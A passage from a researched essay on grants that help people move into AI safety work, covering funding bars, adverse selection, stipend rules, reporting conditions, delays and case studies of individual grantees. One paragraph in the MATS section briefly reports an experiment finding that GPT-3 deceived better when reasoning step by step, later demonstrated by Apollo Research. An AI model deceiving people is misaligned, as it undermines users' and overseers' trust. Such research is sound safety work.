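| November 2023 | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| November 2024 | 9 | 6 | 0 |

The August cases include the physics PhD student who wanted $7,500 to move into AI safety, but give no other details about the person. The near-misses in November 2023 included a software engineer with seven years at prominent technology companies, who wanted $50,000 for six months of courses, experiments and interview preparation. Another applicant, with less than three years' work experience, wanted $40,000 to look for an AI policy role in Washington.

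No such applicants appear on the list a year later, in 2024. Even the smallest request, $6,000 for weekend work on making parts of language models easier to understand, came from someone with a full-time job in industry and papers at major machine learning conferences. Another applicant, who wanted $175,000 for a PhD, had published in major journals on the reliability of AI systems.

In the lists, applicants near the bar came to have more of a track record, but the lists are poor evidence of how large the change was. The August descriptions deliberately left out most of what managers knew about each applicant, so some of those applicants may have had papers too. Managers also chose which cases to write up, and published researchers are more likely to impress donors. Comparing the two November lists is fairer because both describe the applicants in some detail.

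Changes in the fund's bar cannot easily explain the difference. The bar was near its peak in late 2023 and had fallen by mid-2024, so applicants near it should have become weaker, unless the fund raised it again that autumn. It seems more likely that stronger people were applying, or that managers had come to want more evidence. Either way, a beginner in 2024 was probably competing with published researchers for the last of the money.

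In late 2023, the managers thought that grants just above the funding bar were much like those just below it in quality, so small differences could decide these cases. A rejection near the bar is therefore very weak evidence that the applicant is unsuited to research.

### Reasons to refuse

Zhang wrote in August 2023 that the fund rejected most projects because managers did not expect results worth the cost. He also gave anonymised examples of applications that looked promising until someone investigated. In one, an academic presented a line of research as new, but a scientist in a neighbouring field told Zhang that it was common there. In others, the fund had already supported the applicant and thought the results mediocre. Zhang thought this might be the most common reason on his list.

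Some of his examples involved credible evidence of dishonesty or misconduct, such as plagiarism, faked data, broken contracts or harm to colleagues. The ARM Fund likewise tries to keep out people who might commit academic fraud or make others afraid to speak openly. Honesty matters even more when an applicant has little to show, because the manager has to take more of the application on trust.

Managers can overdo such checks. Zhang once held off on funding an applicant because of minor warning signs in their history, and another funder funded the project while he was looking into them. None of his worries came true. He took it as an example of the harm too much caution can do.

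The risk of harm depends on the kind of work. A beginner who studies interpretability badly mostly wastes their own time and the fund's money, but one who approaches politicians may make them less willing to listen to the next person. Caleb Parikh wrote in 2023 that he was generally sceptical of people who went into policy work without first holding a lower-stakes position in a similar area. He made an exception for Jeffrey Ladish, who had worked in information security, including at Anthropic, and was developing his plans with experienced policy professionals. The fund approved $98,000 for Ladish to start an organisation that would explain AI risks to governments and the public.

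Technical work can also do harm by making AI more powerful. In one of Zhang's examples, the application had plenty of buzzwords and a few endorsements, but he and his colleagues could not work out how the project differed from ordinary research on making AI more capable.

### Adverse selection

Zhang's examples illustrate what he called adverse selection. An open fund attracts some people whom better-informed funders have already turned down, sometimes for reasons that don't appear in the application. Suppose, for example, that 20 of 100 applicants have a serious hidden problem. A well-informed funder spots and rejects all 20 and funds 50 of the other 80. The 50 people it rejected then apply to a new funder who knows nothing about them. Of the new funder's applicants, 40% have a hidden problem, compared with 20% of the original group.

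New funders could avoid this by asking the first funder, but often nobody does. One manager heard from several donors who had supported projects because they were sure the Long-Term Future Fund would too, and the donors could pay faster. In several of those cases, the fund had already rejected the project. Zhang also said that funders keep quiet because they may have learned something in confidence, explaining takes time, and publicly criticizing a rejected applicant is unkind and may discourage others. He did not want new funders to treat every rejection as a warning, since the first funder may have been wrong or may never have seen the application.

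A member of Manifund's team replied that he would not put much effort into the problem, because finding the rare big success matters more than avoiding failures. In his example, one project in 100 is worth +1,000, four are worth −100 each and the rest are worth nothing, so funding everything yields +600. If instead two projects are worth +1,000 each and three are worth −1,000 each, funding everything yields −1,000 and careful selection becomes essential. He thought the first case was closer to the truth. He also mentioned that his own forecasting company, Manifold, had looked "pretty sketchy" when it applied for a grant from the blog Astral Codex Ten. The blog's grants programme funded it, although the start-up programme Y Combinator turned it down.

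His argument is stronger for study grants than for most others, because someone who spends three months learning machine learning is unlikely to do damage on the scale of −1,000. Adverse selection is also less of a worry with beginners, because it requires somebody to know something that the new funder doesn't, and usually nobody knows much about a recent graduate from outside the field. It matters more for a person who has been in the field for a few years and keeps needing a new funder.

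Funders now share more applications. EA Funds passed almost all the Long-Term Future Fund's applications to Lightcone Commons where applicants had agreed, as it explained when it closed the fund. In May 2026 Coefficient Giving began evaluating its career-transition applications jointly with BlueDot for several weeks, though Coefficient Giving kept the final decision. Sharing should make funders less likely to miss a problem that another funder already knows about. But if they also share opinions, one manager's mistake can lead several funders to reject the same applicant.

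### Applicants the managers do not know

References and reputations help most with people whom somebody already knows. The fund's critics thought it relied on them too much.

The argument goes back at least to April 2019, when the fund's recommendations drew more than 180 comments. Several readers objected to two grants, worth $40,000 together, for people who had no specific project. (The sum matches the grants to Lummis and Tegan McCaslin.) They thought a manager's personal confidence was not enough to justify a grant, especially when the manager admitted to being unsure. In the same round, another manager recommended three independent researchers partly because he learned a lot about AI safety whenever he talked to them. He disclosed that he had co-founded a company with one of them, and researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute were to assess the quality of all three recipients'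 work.

One reader defended the round by claiming that 20 of the 23 grants first recommended would not have happened without the fund. The reader seems to have counted every grant outside the established organisations, without checking whether other funders had considered the recipients. If the claim were correct, it would be a strong argument for using personal knowledge, because the managers would be finding people nobody else could.

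When the Long-Term Future Fund took questions in December 2020, Jonas Vollmer, who by then ran EA Funds, said he thought some of the April 2019 grants had not been good and some of the critics had been right. He would not name the grants, to protect the recipients. He said donors had seen conflicts of interest in some 2019 grants where there were none, or where the fund had dealt with them properly. He could recall one conflict that the fund might have handled badly, and he believed new procedures would prevent a repeat.

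Rebecca Kagan, a former manager, broadened the criticism in a 2023 comment on abergal's essay. She wrote that managers had a fair amount of power but very little time and little training or support, so they relied on their own networks and on other people's impressions. This made known applicants much more likely to get money. The fund found it easy to support people from effective altruism and the closely related rationalist community, but was much less likely to notice promising people outside them. Kagan had left because of her duties on the board of the fund's parent charity after FTX collapsed, and she did not return because she had become sceptical of moving money mainly within existing social circles with little supervision.

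Her account is credible because she had done the job, but it is hard to tell how large the effect was. A known applicant may do better because the manager likes them, or because the manager has real information about them. To separate these explanations, a fund could remove names and connections from a sample of applications and have a second manager score them. It could then compare both sets of scores with what the applicants went on to do. The comparison would need to include rejected applicants, since any talented outsiders the fund missed would be among them.

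The managers' practical defence was that they were making small grants in little time, and that someone who knows the field can get a trusted colleague's opinion in a few minutes. They also thought they were already helping people whom others overlooked. In the 2020 discussion Adam Gleave, then a manager, argued that employers avoid risky candidates for good reason, because firing people damages morale and trial periods take up a lot of supervisors' time. As a result, some people who might be excellent are not hired, and a fund can take a chance on them. This is a good reason to fund unproven people, but it does not answer Kagan's objection, because a fund can take many such chances and still choose nearly everyone from the same circles.

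Kagan proposed hiring managers with more time and less expertise, from a wider pool, and giving them more support. abergal agreed that a full-time chair could help but doubted that the fund should lower its standards for managers. She had found that weaker evaluators sometimes wanted to reject an excellent application or overlooked a serious problem in a bad one. She could rarely spot these mistakes from their summaries, so she had to read the whole application herself. She was confident that lower standards for managers would make the grants worse, though unsure by how much, and thought some other arrangement might be better overall. Parikh had also been disappointed by experiments with hiring managers he was less excited about, but he was keen to create junior positions with more supervision.

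A reader suggested a compromise in which junior evaluators would rate each application for possible harm and decide the low-risk ones alone. A senior manager would check only the risky applications that the junior evaluators wanted to fund. That would suit small study grants well. The main danger is that junior evaluators would reject unusual people whom a more experienced manager would have recognised as promising, so the senior manager would also need to read a sample of the rejections.

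Funders in 2026 differ in their approach. The Transformative AI Fund comes closer to what Kagan wanted. It has a full-time head, and EA Funds was hiring a full-time grantmaker when it launched the fund in August. People can apply without an introduction, and the fund expects many of its best grants to be for things it would not have known to ask for. But it also wants its new grantmaker to know the field well enough to have independent views, so it has not accepted Kagan's view on expertise. Lightcone Commons relies more on evaluators with other work in the field. A commenter on the EA Funds announcement expected many recipients of the old fund's remaining money to be friends or former colleagues of the people awarding it. The commenter thought this was inevitable in such a small field, and acceptable if everyone recognised it.

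BlueDot tells applicants for its *Rapid Grants*, which go up to $20,000, that they are more likely to succeed if they have taken or taught one of its courses, or are active in the AI safety or biosecurity community. It has made 1,362 of these grants, averaging about $3,200, and usually decides within about five days. Few funders could look closely at so many strangers that quickly. An outsider can get into a course more easily than a circle of friends, and the course gives the funder some work to look at, but someone who cannot spare the time for it still starts at a disadvantage.

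## Setting the amount, length and conditions

Once a Long-Term Future Fund manager had decided that an applicant was worth funding, they had to settle on a figure. For new and unproven people, managers usually aimed for about 70% of what the person would earn in industry. Caleb Parikh set out the procedure in an appendix to the payout report by Bergal and colleagues:

1. Estimate what the applicant would earn for similar work in an industry job, in the place where they plan to do the funded work.
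2. Compare the request with 70% of that salary over the length of the grant.
3. If the two are close, pay what the applicant asked for.
4. If they are far apart, consider changing the amount, taking into account things like the person's track record.

Managers cut high requests more readily than they raised low ones. The fund's chair and the director of EA Funds then reviewed the figure.

The 30% discount was a compromise between paying so little that able people take jobs in industry instead and paying so much that grants attract people who want an income without a boss. Parikh thought some recipients could earn over $400,000 a year doing similar research at AI companies. Oliver Habryka, who used the same figure for the discount, worried about applicants who expected to "get away without a ton of legible progress". He also wanted a standard that applicants could work out for themselves,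 without much negotiation.

For someone who could earn $150,000 a year, a six-month grant at 70% of salary is $52,500. But employers usually also provide benefits such as health insurance and pay part of the payroll taxes, while grant recipients have to cover these costs themselves. Habryka thought self-employed people should get 20 to 40% more for this reason, which would raise the grant to between $63,000 and $73,500. If he is right about the extra costs, $52,500 is worth as much as six months at a salary of $75,000 to $87,500, so the real pay cut is 42% to 50%.

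Paying more means funding fewer people. With $1 million, a fund could support 19 people at $52,500 but only 13 at $73,500. Habryka was unsure what to do about this, but after FTX collapsed he thought it plausible that the fund should cut stipends substantially and accept losing a lot of talented people, so that it could cope better with sudden losses of money.

The estimate depends on location. If the same person lived somewhere that paid $60,000 for the job, the grant would be $21,000. A guest manager also adjusted for very high and very low salaries. Someone who could earn $300,000 would probably get less than the $105,000 that the rule gives for six months, while someone who could earn $50,000 might get their full salary or more, which is at least $25,000 instead of $17,500. The manager also considered whether the applicant had a family to support and how good the research was.

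The rule is hardest to apply to beginners, and managers used it most often for them. Many beginners have never had an industry job, so the manager has to guess what they could earn. If the person in the example could really earn only $100,000 a year, $52,500 is slightly more than six months' pay, and the discount no longer discourages anyone.

Actual grants were often much smaller than the example. About two dozen grants in the payout report funded one person for six months of AI safety study or research. They range from $4,524 to $70,000, with a median close to $30,000. If that median were exactly 70% of industry pay, the industry salary would be about $86,000 a year. Location explains some of the spread. Iván Godoy, for example, received $6,000 to study and do research full time and start a group in Buenos Aires. Some recipients probably also received small grants because they didn't ask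 for more. Wise (2022) warned in *Things for grant applicants to remember about living expenses* that some applicants are too frugal, while others ask for more than makes sense.

### What different grants buy

| What the money was for | Recipient | Amount | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending an online course in deep reinforcement learning | Anonymous | $1,400 | n/a |
| Equipment for AI safety research | Tim Farrelly | $3,900 | n/a |
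| Three months learning machine learning and alignment, with the aim of designing a course | Tomislav Kurtovic | $5,500 | about $1,830 |
| Six months continuing research begun at MATS | Jeremy Gillen | $40,000 | about $6,670 |
| A year of study and research, to move from academic philosophy into alignment | Brian Porter | $60,000 | $5,000 |
| Nine months of part-time research, to test fit for theoretical work | Magdalena Wache | $62,040 | about $6,890 |

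A grant that covers only a course fee or a new computer helps someone who already has the time and lacks that one thing, but not someone who has to work full time to pay rent.

Three months is enough to get through a curriculum or replicate a paper, but probably not to do both and then carry out an original project. In six months, a recipient can drop a first idea that fails and try another. A year-long grant gives someone more reason to risk leaving a secure job, but it commits the funder to twice the money of a six-month grant before anyone knows how the work is going.

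Part-time grants let people stay in a job or degree program while they find out whether the work suits them. Coefficient Giving funded Robi Rahman for four months of part-time self-study and internships while he finished a master's degree in data science. These grants aren't necessarily cheap, since Wache received more per month than Porter. The Long-Term Future Fund made some part-time grants, although it generally expected recipients to work full time. BlueDot does not let recipients of its career transition grants hold even a part-time job.

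### Conditions

Long-Term Future Fund recipients signed an agreement that covered the grant's purpose, the records they had to keep and when the fund could reclaim the money. They also had to send a progress report every six months, so someone on a three-month grant would usually have finished before the first was due. The fund's managers experimented with office hours, which some recipients used to get feedback. The managers do not seem to have required a mentor as a rule, though some grants depended on one. Max Kaufmann, for example, received $45,000 to work for nine months with the alignment researcher Owain Evans and others.

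Recipients of BlueDot's career transition grants send a short update every week on what they produced, what they learned and how their thinking changed. They also have regular calls to decide whether to continue, change or narrow the plan, and they write a report at the end. BlueDot expects plans to change. In an earlier version of its guidance, it told applicants that it did not want "six months alone with a laptop". For its smaller Rapid Grants, BlueDot asks only for a short report within 60 days of the end, but recipients need written approval before making a material change. Coefficient Giving wants recipients to report any other income during the grant and may then change the grant's amount or length.

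Davis (2018) argued against heavy reporting in *An Update to How We're Thinking About Grant Check-Ins*. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had expected to review every grant in depth, but found this less useful than it had hoped because it expected many hits-based grants to fail. Staff chose informal phone calls about every six months, and noted anything that changed their expectations or taught them something about giving.

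Most of Davis's examples are grants to organisations, where staff have managers and colleagues. A person working alone can spend two months stuck on a bad idea without anyone noticing. Frequent contact is therefore more useful for individuals, mainly because it replaces the supervision they would get in a job.

Checking in with grantees takes staff time. If a weekly update takes ten minutes to read and answer, and the funder also holds two one-hour calls, a six-month grant requires a little more than six hours. At $100 an hour, that costs about $630, which is about 1% of a $52,500 grant but 13% of a $5,000 one. Doing this for 250 six-month grants a year would have taken about half of the Long-Term Future Fund's staff time, going by Habryka's estimate of 1.5 full-time staff.

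Requiring a particular output is riskier, because the best use of the time may change. Coefficient Giving funded Bryce Cai to explore technical AI safety, and he planned to work through introductory projects. When SecureBio, which works on biological risks, offered him an internship, he dropped that plan and built a test of how well AI agents can use biology software to design proteins. If his grant had required him to finish the introductory projects, he would have had to turn the internship down or renegotiate.

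A mentor could help a beginner notice when a plan has stopped making sense, but requiring one would shut out applicants who don't know anybody in the field. Offering introductions, as BlueDot sometimes does, would be fairer. For a grant of several months, a brief weekly update and the freedom to change course after telling the funder seem reasonable. For a course fee, a receipt and a short report are probably enough.

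Some funders would like to tie payments to results. One Long-Term Future Fund manager was keen to do more of this for speculative projects, but said that agreeing on the criteria could easily double the time needed to evaluate an application. The same manager was nervous about reclaiming money for poor progress unless both sides had defined good progress in advance, but was much more willing to reclaim it if the recipient had spent it on something else. A reader proposed checking effort instead, and wanted evidence of roughly five or six months' full-time work for one grant that had not produced what the recipient promised. Checking effort suits study grants well, because an honest attempt may produce little visible output.

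### Slow decisions and gaps between grants

The Long-Term Future Fund's median response time was 29 days in 2022 and early 2023, while its mean over its whole history was 54 days as of August 2023. The two figures cover different periods, and abergal called the mean very unstable, but a few very long waits could explain the gap. For example, if nine applicants wait 29 days and a tenth applicant waits 279, the median is 29 days and the mean is 54.

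Rolling applications were part of the reason for the delays. Managers with other jobs had to track many separate deadlines, whereas under the old system they could plan for one busy stretch per round. abergal also had to check most decisions herself, and newer managers took up more of her time. She eventually changed the application form to warn people that the fund might miss their deadlines and to suggest also applying elsewhere.

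A late answer can cost an applicant money even if the grant is approved. A psychotherapist applied to EA Funds on 20 October for a grant that had to be decided by 24 November, and stopped taking new clients in case the money came through. The deadline passed without an answer, and on 18 December the applicant was still waiting, with a promise of a decision within a week. People can plan around a long wait if they know about it, and one commenter on the fund's delays thought it worse to expect an answer in 30 days and wait 35 than to expect it in 90 and wait 85.

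Slow decisions also make short grants less useful. If a decision takes 54 days, someone on a three-month grant who wants to continue without a break has to reapply after about five weeks, probably with little to show. On a six-month grant, they could wait until after the fourth month. Even then, a pause at the funder can leave them without income. According to *EA Funds' Grantmaking Pause runs 1 June* (2025), EA Funds would not process requests submitted after 9 May until at least 1 August, so someone who applied a day late faced a wait of nearly 12 weeks.

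Some funders now decide faster. BlueDot decides on career transition grants in about two weeks, and Coefficient Giving aims for six weeks. EA Funds has made speed a priority for the Transformative AI Fund, but it has not promised a specific decision time and expects to be slower in the first few months.

### Living on a grant

Wagner (2022), in *Grantees*, asked people funded by grants how they managed their finances and careers. Steven Byrnes, an independent researcher in the United States, replied that grant income was considerably worse than the same amount of salary, even before counting an employer's benefits. He paid for his own health plan, disability insurance and retirement savings. Another commenter noted that American employees can get unemployment insurance when a job ends, but contractors generally can't.

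Byrnes was less worried about job security. He kept his job until his first one-year grant was final, and his renewals had always arrived before the money ran out. Linchuan Zhang thought this was too optimistic a guide for first-time recipients. A funder may reasonably pay for a trial that has only a 20% chance of revealing someone amazing, so he advised recipients not to consider a three-month or one-year grant as secure as a normal job.

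First-time applicants can easily miss some costs. Wise listed student loan payments, equipment, car repairs and the employer's share of payroll tax. Applicants may also need to plan insurance well before the grant starts, because many American policies that replace income during illness or after childbirth cover a pregnancy only if the person bought the policy before becoming pregnant, and often not in the policy's first 9 or 12 months.

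Recipients also have to find their own colleagues and workspace. The Long-Term Future Fund did not normally provide an office or operational support, although some grants included money for desk space. BlueDot connects recipients with one another, which may reduce isolation but does not replace working beside someone every day.

How a grant is taxed depends heavily on the country. In the discussion that Wagner started, a recipient in Brazil said a tax lawyer had judged a Long-Term Future Fund research grant exempt from income tax. Jay Bailey found that Australia exempts some scholarships for full-time students, but that he had to pay tax on a grant for independent study. Wise suggested asking other recipients in the same country what they pay.

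The Long-Term Future Fund's lawyers asked it to explain publicly who was eligible, how it set stipends and how upskilling grants served its charitable purpose. Under BlueDot's agreement, the recipient is not an employee, worker or contractor. BlueDot cannot send money to 23 countries and territories, including China and India.

These rules can also make stricter conditions expensive for recipients. The Brazilian exemption applies only if the grant is not payment for services, and a Swedish commenter said that Sweden requires the whole sum to be paid at once. A funder who pays monthly, or only when the recipient delivers agreed work, may therefore leave the recipient with a tax bill that a lump sum with looser terms would have avoided.

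## Reading the funded months as a test of the person

When a grant runs out, the recipient often applies for another, usually larger one, and the funder has to decide whether the first went well enough to justify it.

A manager can learn from an application what someone has done before, usually for a boss or a teacher, and what they hope to do next, but it is much harder to predict how they will work alone. After three to six months, the manager has evidence of whether they kept going without supervision, finished things, dropped plans that had stopped making sense, and still wanted to do the work. The quality of that evidence depends on how they spent the time and how much of their work other people saw.

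### Jay Bailey's upskilling grant

Jay Bailey, a software engineer from Brisbane, described his grant in *Reflections on my 5-month alignment upskilling grant*. He had a computer science degree that included little maths, from a university ranked around 1,000th, and three and a half years of work experience, including 18 months at Amazon. All he knew of machine learning came from half of an online course he was taking in his spare time.

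When he applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, he gave three figures, 50%, 75% and 100% of his contractor pay, and said he might not accept the lowest. The fund chose 75% and added money for tutors and computing power. It approved the grant in June 2022, and Bergal and colleagues list it at $79,120. This was an expensive test, at more than two and a half times the typical six-month grant of about $30,000.

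Bailey planned to do about 25 hours of concentrated work a week but managed about 20, and as few as 15 in some weeks. He had worried about losing motivation, but he never went a week without working. He felt guilty about the missing hours, though a funder would probably have found his record reassuring, because no application can show that someone will work steadily for five months with nobody checking.

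In that time he took a first course in linear algebra, studied basic probability and learned some calculus ("poorly", by his own account). He reproduced several algorithms for reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by rewarding it for good actions. He also completed about three-quarters of an intensive machine learning curriculum and built from scratch a transformer, the kind of neural network behind modern language models.

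Bailey often felt from week to week that he was getting little done, so he judged his progress by listing what he had learned and made. A funder would have had to take his word for most of the list, but two items reflected other people's judgment. The ARENA course used his explanation of a well-known algorithm as teaching material, and MATS offered him a place under the alignment researcher Owain Evans, alongside at least three PhD students from top-20 universities.

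He probably got into MATS because he had changed his plan. He had meant to go deeper into reinforcement learning, but he saw that the field was moving towards language models. He had left part of his study plan open for a subject he would choose later, and he used it for transformers. He had also shown the plan to people at organisations where he hoped to work, and their advice helped him cut a lot of preliminary maths.

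MATS paid its own stipend, and Bailey did not want two incomes for the same weeks, so he planned to do another six to eight weeks of study afterwards, or repay the grant money if he couldn't. A funder can learn something about a grantee's honesty from a decision like that.

By the end of the five months, there was good evidence that Bailey could teach himself, take advice and build things that worked, but very little about his research, because he had done none before the preparatory part of MATS.

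### His first year of research

The next year went much less smoothly. In *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research*, Bailey wrote that he had treated getting into MATS as the goal and had applied to any mentor who might accept him. Both Evans and Beth Barnes accepted him. Barnes worked on evaluations, which test what AI models can do and whether they are dangerous. Bailey doubted that governments or companies would act on the results, so he chose Evans. He had not talked to Barnes first and did not know that her group was already testing GPT-4, the OpenAI model whose release in March 2023 helped persuade governments to take AI risk seriously.

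The projects at MATS were not ready when Bailey arrived. While he waited, he and another participant spent a day or two testing whether GPT-3, an older model, was better at deception when it reasoned step by step, and found that it was. Evans asked them not to publish, in case the idea helped make AI more capable. Bailey agreed, but afterwards he was less inclined to start things on his own. He also spent time on mathematics, where he had no hope of catching up with former olympiad competitors, instead of building on his strength in engineering. He did not think he got much done.

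The deception experiment was probably the best early sign that Bailey could do research, and no funder could have seen it. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, later demonstrated an improved version at the British government's AI Safety Summit.

Bailey then moved into interpretability. The studying went well, so he applied to MATS again, under the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. Applicants had to do a two-week research sprint in pairs. Bailey's partner already had a project in mind and, because of the time difference, was always a day ahead. After a week the partner, who was doing most of the work, suggested that they finish separately. Bailey struggled on for a couple of days, then gave up and concluded that he was not suited to interpretability research, although he had already accepted six months' funding to do it.

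That project was with Joseph Bloom, who was studying decision transformers on his own grant. They had planned to work together in Australia, but Bloom moved to Britain. Bailey had trouble putting in the hours and assumed he was just being unproductive. Later he realised he had not known how to start, and had put off asking Bloom for information because he thought he should manage without it.

Things improved when Bloom began giving Bailey small engineering tasks. Bailey explained why with an example in which Bloom is five times as productive as Bailey at research but only twice as productive at engineering. Two hours of Bailey's engineering then save Bloom one hour, in which Bloom can do research that would take Bailey five. Bloom did almost all the analysis in their final write-up, but Bailey made or improved many of the figures.

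By late 2023 governments had become interested in evaluations, and Bailey went back to working on them. He got far in Apollo's hiring process but wasn't offered a job, then accepted a position at the British government's AI task force, which became the AI Security Institute. According to his forum profile, *Jay Bailey*, he stayed for 18 months and is now head of technology and standards at Arcadia Impact. He runs and reviews contributions to Inspect Evals, a public collection of AI evaluations that Arcadia maintains for the institute.

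A funder reviewing Bailey at the end of 2022 would probably have renewed his grant. In mid-2023 the same funder could reasonably have turned him down, a few months before a government hired him. The evidence was sound both times, but it concerned different kinds of work, so a funder who asked only whether he was good at AI safety would have got two different answers. His study grant had shown that he was an engineer who learned quickly, and the sprint had shown that he was a poor fit for interpretability research.

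His accounts also vary with the audience. In a testimonial on MATS's *Jay Bailey* page, he calls the programme "an excellent environment to get productive work done". That could be true even if he did little there, but a funder who had read only the testimonial would have expected more finished work.

### Two other grants, and two near-misses

Lucy Farnik, another software engineer, raised money through Manifund to study how language models represent goals. In her progress report, she wrote that this had proved out of reach. She switched to simpler subjects, such as how models represent grammar, and then to how they pass intermediate results from one layer to the next, which she continued to study at MATS under Nanda. She had written in her original proposal that she would move to easier problems if necessary, so the change is much better evidence of judgement than if she had thought of it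 only after failing.

People whose grants go badly seldom write about them. One reader thanked Bailey for his honesty, saying that most public accounts leave out the failed experiments, and Bailey replied that this omission was the main reason he wrote the post. The closest thing to a thoroughly disappointing case is one of the invented applicants on the Long-Term Future Fund's August 2023 list.

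This applicant had a doctorate in computer science, and the fund had already paid them to study machine learning safety, "without substantial results". They asked for $85,000 for a year of research in agent foundations, the theory of what it means for something to pursue goals. The managers listed the request among those they would fund only at the old bar of 2.0. So in mid-2022, a disappointing study grant would not necessarily have stopped someone from getting a large research grant.

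Bailey also changed subject after poor results, so a change of subject is not a bad sign in itself. But he chose work that used his strengths and gave quick feedback, whereas the invented applicant wanted a subject in which even good researchers can go a year with little to show. After spending another $85,000, the fund might still not have known whether the applicant was any good.

Fairly good results on an earlier grant were not always enough to win another. The Long-Term Future Fund's November 2023 list of narrowly rejected applications includes two from earlier grantees. One wanted $50,000 for nine months of work on lie detectors for language models. They had two workshop papers, and a smaller grant from the fund had gone fairly well, but its results did not rank in the top 5% of the previous year's. The other wanted $25,000 to continue work on a language model that plays chess, after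 a year on an earlier grant had produced a training dataset and some initial analysis.

### Small grants that led to larger ones

Three people's grants show staged funding in the fund's public records.

| Recipient | Decided | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max Kaufmann | April 2022 | $7,000 | Technical alignment research |
| | November 2022 | $20,000 | Four months of research to test his fit for the field |
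| | March 2023 | $45,000 | Nine months working with Owain Evans and others |
| Amrita Nair | July 2022 | $1,000 | Three months of study to test her fit |
| | February 2023 | $5,000 | Three months on an experiment proposed by Evan Hubinger |
| Alexander Turner | 2020 | $30,000 | When and why AI systems would seek power |
| | 2021 | $30,000 | How to keep an AI from causing side effects |
| | 2022 | $31,500 | A year's supplement to a research fellowship |
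| | March 2023 | $115,411 | A project by a team of five on steering a model's behaviour from inside |
| | April 2023 | $220,000 | A year's full-time stipend |

Kaufmann's last two grants both come to $5,000 a month, so the fund gave him more time rather than higher monthly pay. It approved the nine-month grant at about the time the four-month one would have run out, which probably spared him a long gap between grants. Nair's grants went from general study to a particular experiment, which is easier to judge.

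The increase in Turner's grants partly reflects what the money was for. The 2022 grant topped up a fellowship, while the $220,000 grant was his whole income for a year. But Oliver Habryka, who evaluated the larger grant, also had more confidence in him by then, because Turner had kept getting interesting results from directions that Habryka thought unpromising. When a project goes well, it can be hard to know whether to credit the person or the idea. The person probably deserves more of the credit if the idea looked unpromising, though the grant manager may also have been wrong about the idea. Habryka thought he had been at least partly wrong, and wrote that it was more important to encourage work that showed this than work whose effects he was already sure of.

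Renewals also reflect familiarity. When someone applies again, the managers know their name, may have read their reports and can probably think of somebody to ask about them. Rebecca Kagan objected under abergal's essay that known applicants had a large advantage. Her criticism applies to renewals too, because an earlier grant makes an applicant known whether or not it went well. Hubinger, who proposed Nair's experiment, had been one of the fund's managers, so his former colleagues could easily check whether the idea was good, an advantage that a stranger with an equally good idea would not have had.

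The fund's near-misses show that it turned down some past recipients. But its public list includes only grants it approved, so readers can't tell from it how many people with a first grant of $1,000 or $7,000 asked for more and were refused, or never asked. If the fund renewed nearly everyone who applied again, these sequences are weak evidence that it was screening people.

### What a test can save

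This example uses assumed figures to show when staged funding is worthwhile. A funder gives 100 people $35,000 each, and 10 of them are strong, meaning they would become researchers well worth supporting. During the grant, 60% of the strong people and 15% of the others produce good work. Everyone who produces good work gets a second grant of $80,000.

On average, 6 strong people and 13.5 others produce good work, so a person with a good result has about a 31% chance of being strong, up from 10% at the start. The funder spends $3.5 million on first grants and $1.56 million on second ones, or about $840,000 for each of the six strong people it keeps. Giving everyone both grants would keep all ten strong people but cost $11.5 million, or $1.15 million each.

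| Who gets a second grant | Number of second grants | Chance that a recipient is strong | Cost per strong person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with good results, if 15% of the others produce good work | 19.5 | 31% | about $840,000 |
| Those with good results, if 25% of the others do | 28.5 | 21% | about $960,000 |
| Those with good results, if 40% of the others do | 42 | 14% | about $1.14 million |
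| Everyone | 100 | 10% | $1.15 million |

Even in the top row, more than two-thirds of the second grants go to people who are not strong. If 40% of the people who are not strong can produce good work, testing saves less than $10,000 per strong person, and the funder still loses four of the ten.

Giving strong people a better chance to show what they can do helps even more. If 80% of them produced good work, and only 15% of the others did, the cost would fall to about $650,000.

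The example treats the first $35,000 only as the cost of a test. But the recipients also learn something, and some of their projects are useful, so a funder might reasonably pay for the first stage even if the test were poor.

### Why the results can mislead

Studying produces little that a fund manager can inspect. A reader of the August 2023 list wanted to know how the Long-Term Future Fund judged whether upskilling grants had succeeded, and it is hard to see how a manager could do so from a grantee's report alone. Bailey, for example, rated his linear algebra as solid and his calculus as poor, but another person with the same knowledge might have rated both as solid.

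Working alone can make a capable person look weak. During the months with Bloom, Bailey produced little because he lacked information and did not know where to begin, and he concluded that circumstances cause poor productivity more often than people think. A funder who saw only the output would probably have blamed him, as he blamed himself. Linchuan Zhang also thought being an independent researcher was unpleasant in several ways and that a group might help, although he doubted the fund favoured groups over individuals.

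Theory is harder to judge than experiments because good results can take years and few people can assess them. When Habryka recommended $100,000 for Vanessa Kosoy, an established researcher in the mathematical theory of alignment, he had found nobody else who could explain her work to him fairly simply. He relied largely on references and her contributions to other discussions. A beginner in the same subject would have few references, and six months of honest work might produce nothing that a manager could use to judge them.

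If a second grant depends on a good result, recipients also have a reason to choose projects that are likely to work. Suppose 100 recipients all replicate a well-understood experiment, and 90% of the strong people and 70% of the others succeed. A success then raises the chance that someone is strong from 10% to only 12.5%, so the funder would learn almost nothing about who is strong from the 72 good results. Farnik's attempt to interpret goals was more informative even though it failed, because she had to decide what to do next.

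AI tools weaken the evidence from a finished grant, just as they weaken the evidence from an applicant's work samples. A newcomer who had reproduced several algorithms and built a transformer in 2022 had clearly learned how to do it, but in late 2026 a coding agent could have done most of that work.

Bailey now works on Inspect Evals, for example, which provides workflows in which AI agents prepare a new evaluation for submission, check it against some of the project's standards and fix failing tests. Bailey has spent most of a quarter on this kind of tooling. The tooling helps contributors, but a tidy submission now shows less about the person who sent it.

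Judging whether an evaluation is any good still takes careful analysis and often knowledge of the field. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025), a paper from Arcadia Impact about the collection, lists this among the main difficulties of maintaining it. A grantmaker has the same difficulty judging a recipient's project. In the example above, AI tools could easily raise the share of other recipients with apparently good work from 15% towards 40%, which is enough to remove nearly all the savings.

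The tools also change which skills a funder should look for. People who can only carry out clear instructions are less useful than they were in 2022. The ability to choose a good question, notice that a result is wrong and decide what to try next is still valuable, but a polished report is poor evidence of that ability.

### Making the test more informative

A funder can ask the recipient to end a study grant with a small independent project. After four months of courses, even a few weeks on an open question would show more about research ability than another course. The recipient and the funder should agree beforehand on the question and on what the recipient will do if it proves too hard. An agreed fallback lets the funder distinguish a sensible change of direction from drifting. Farnik's proposal had one, and Bailey's plan left room for one.

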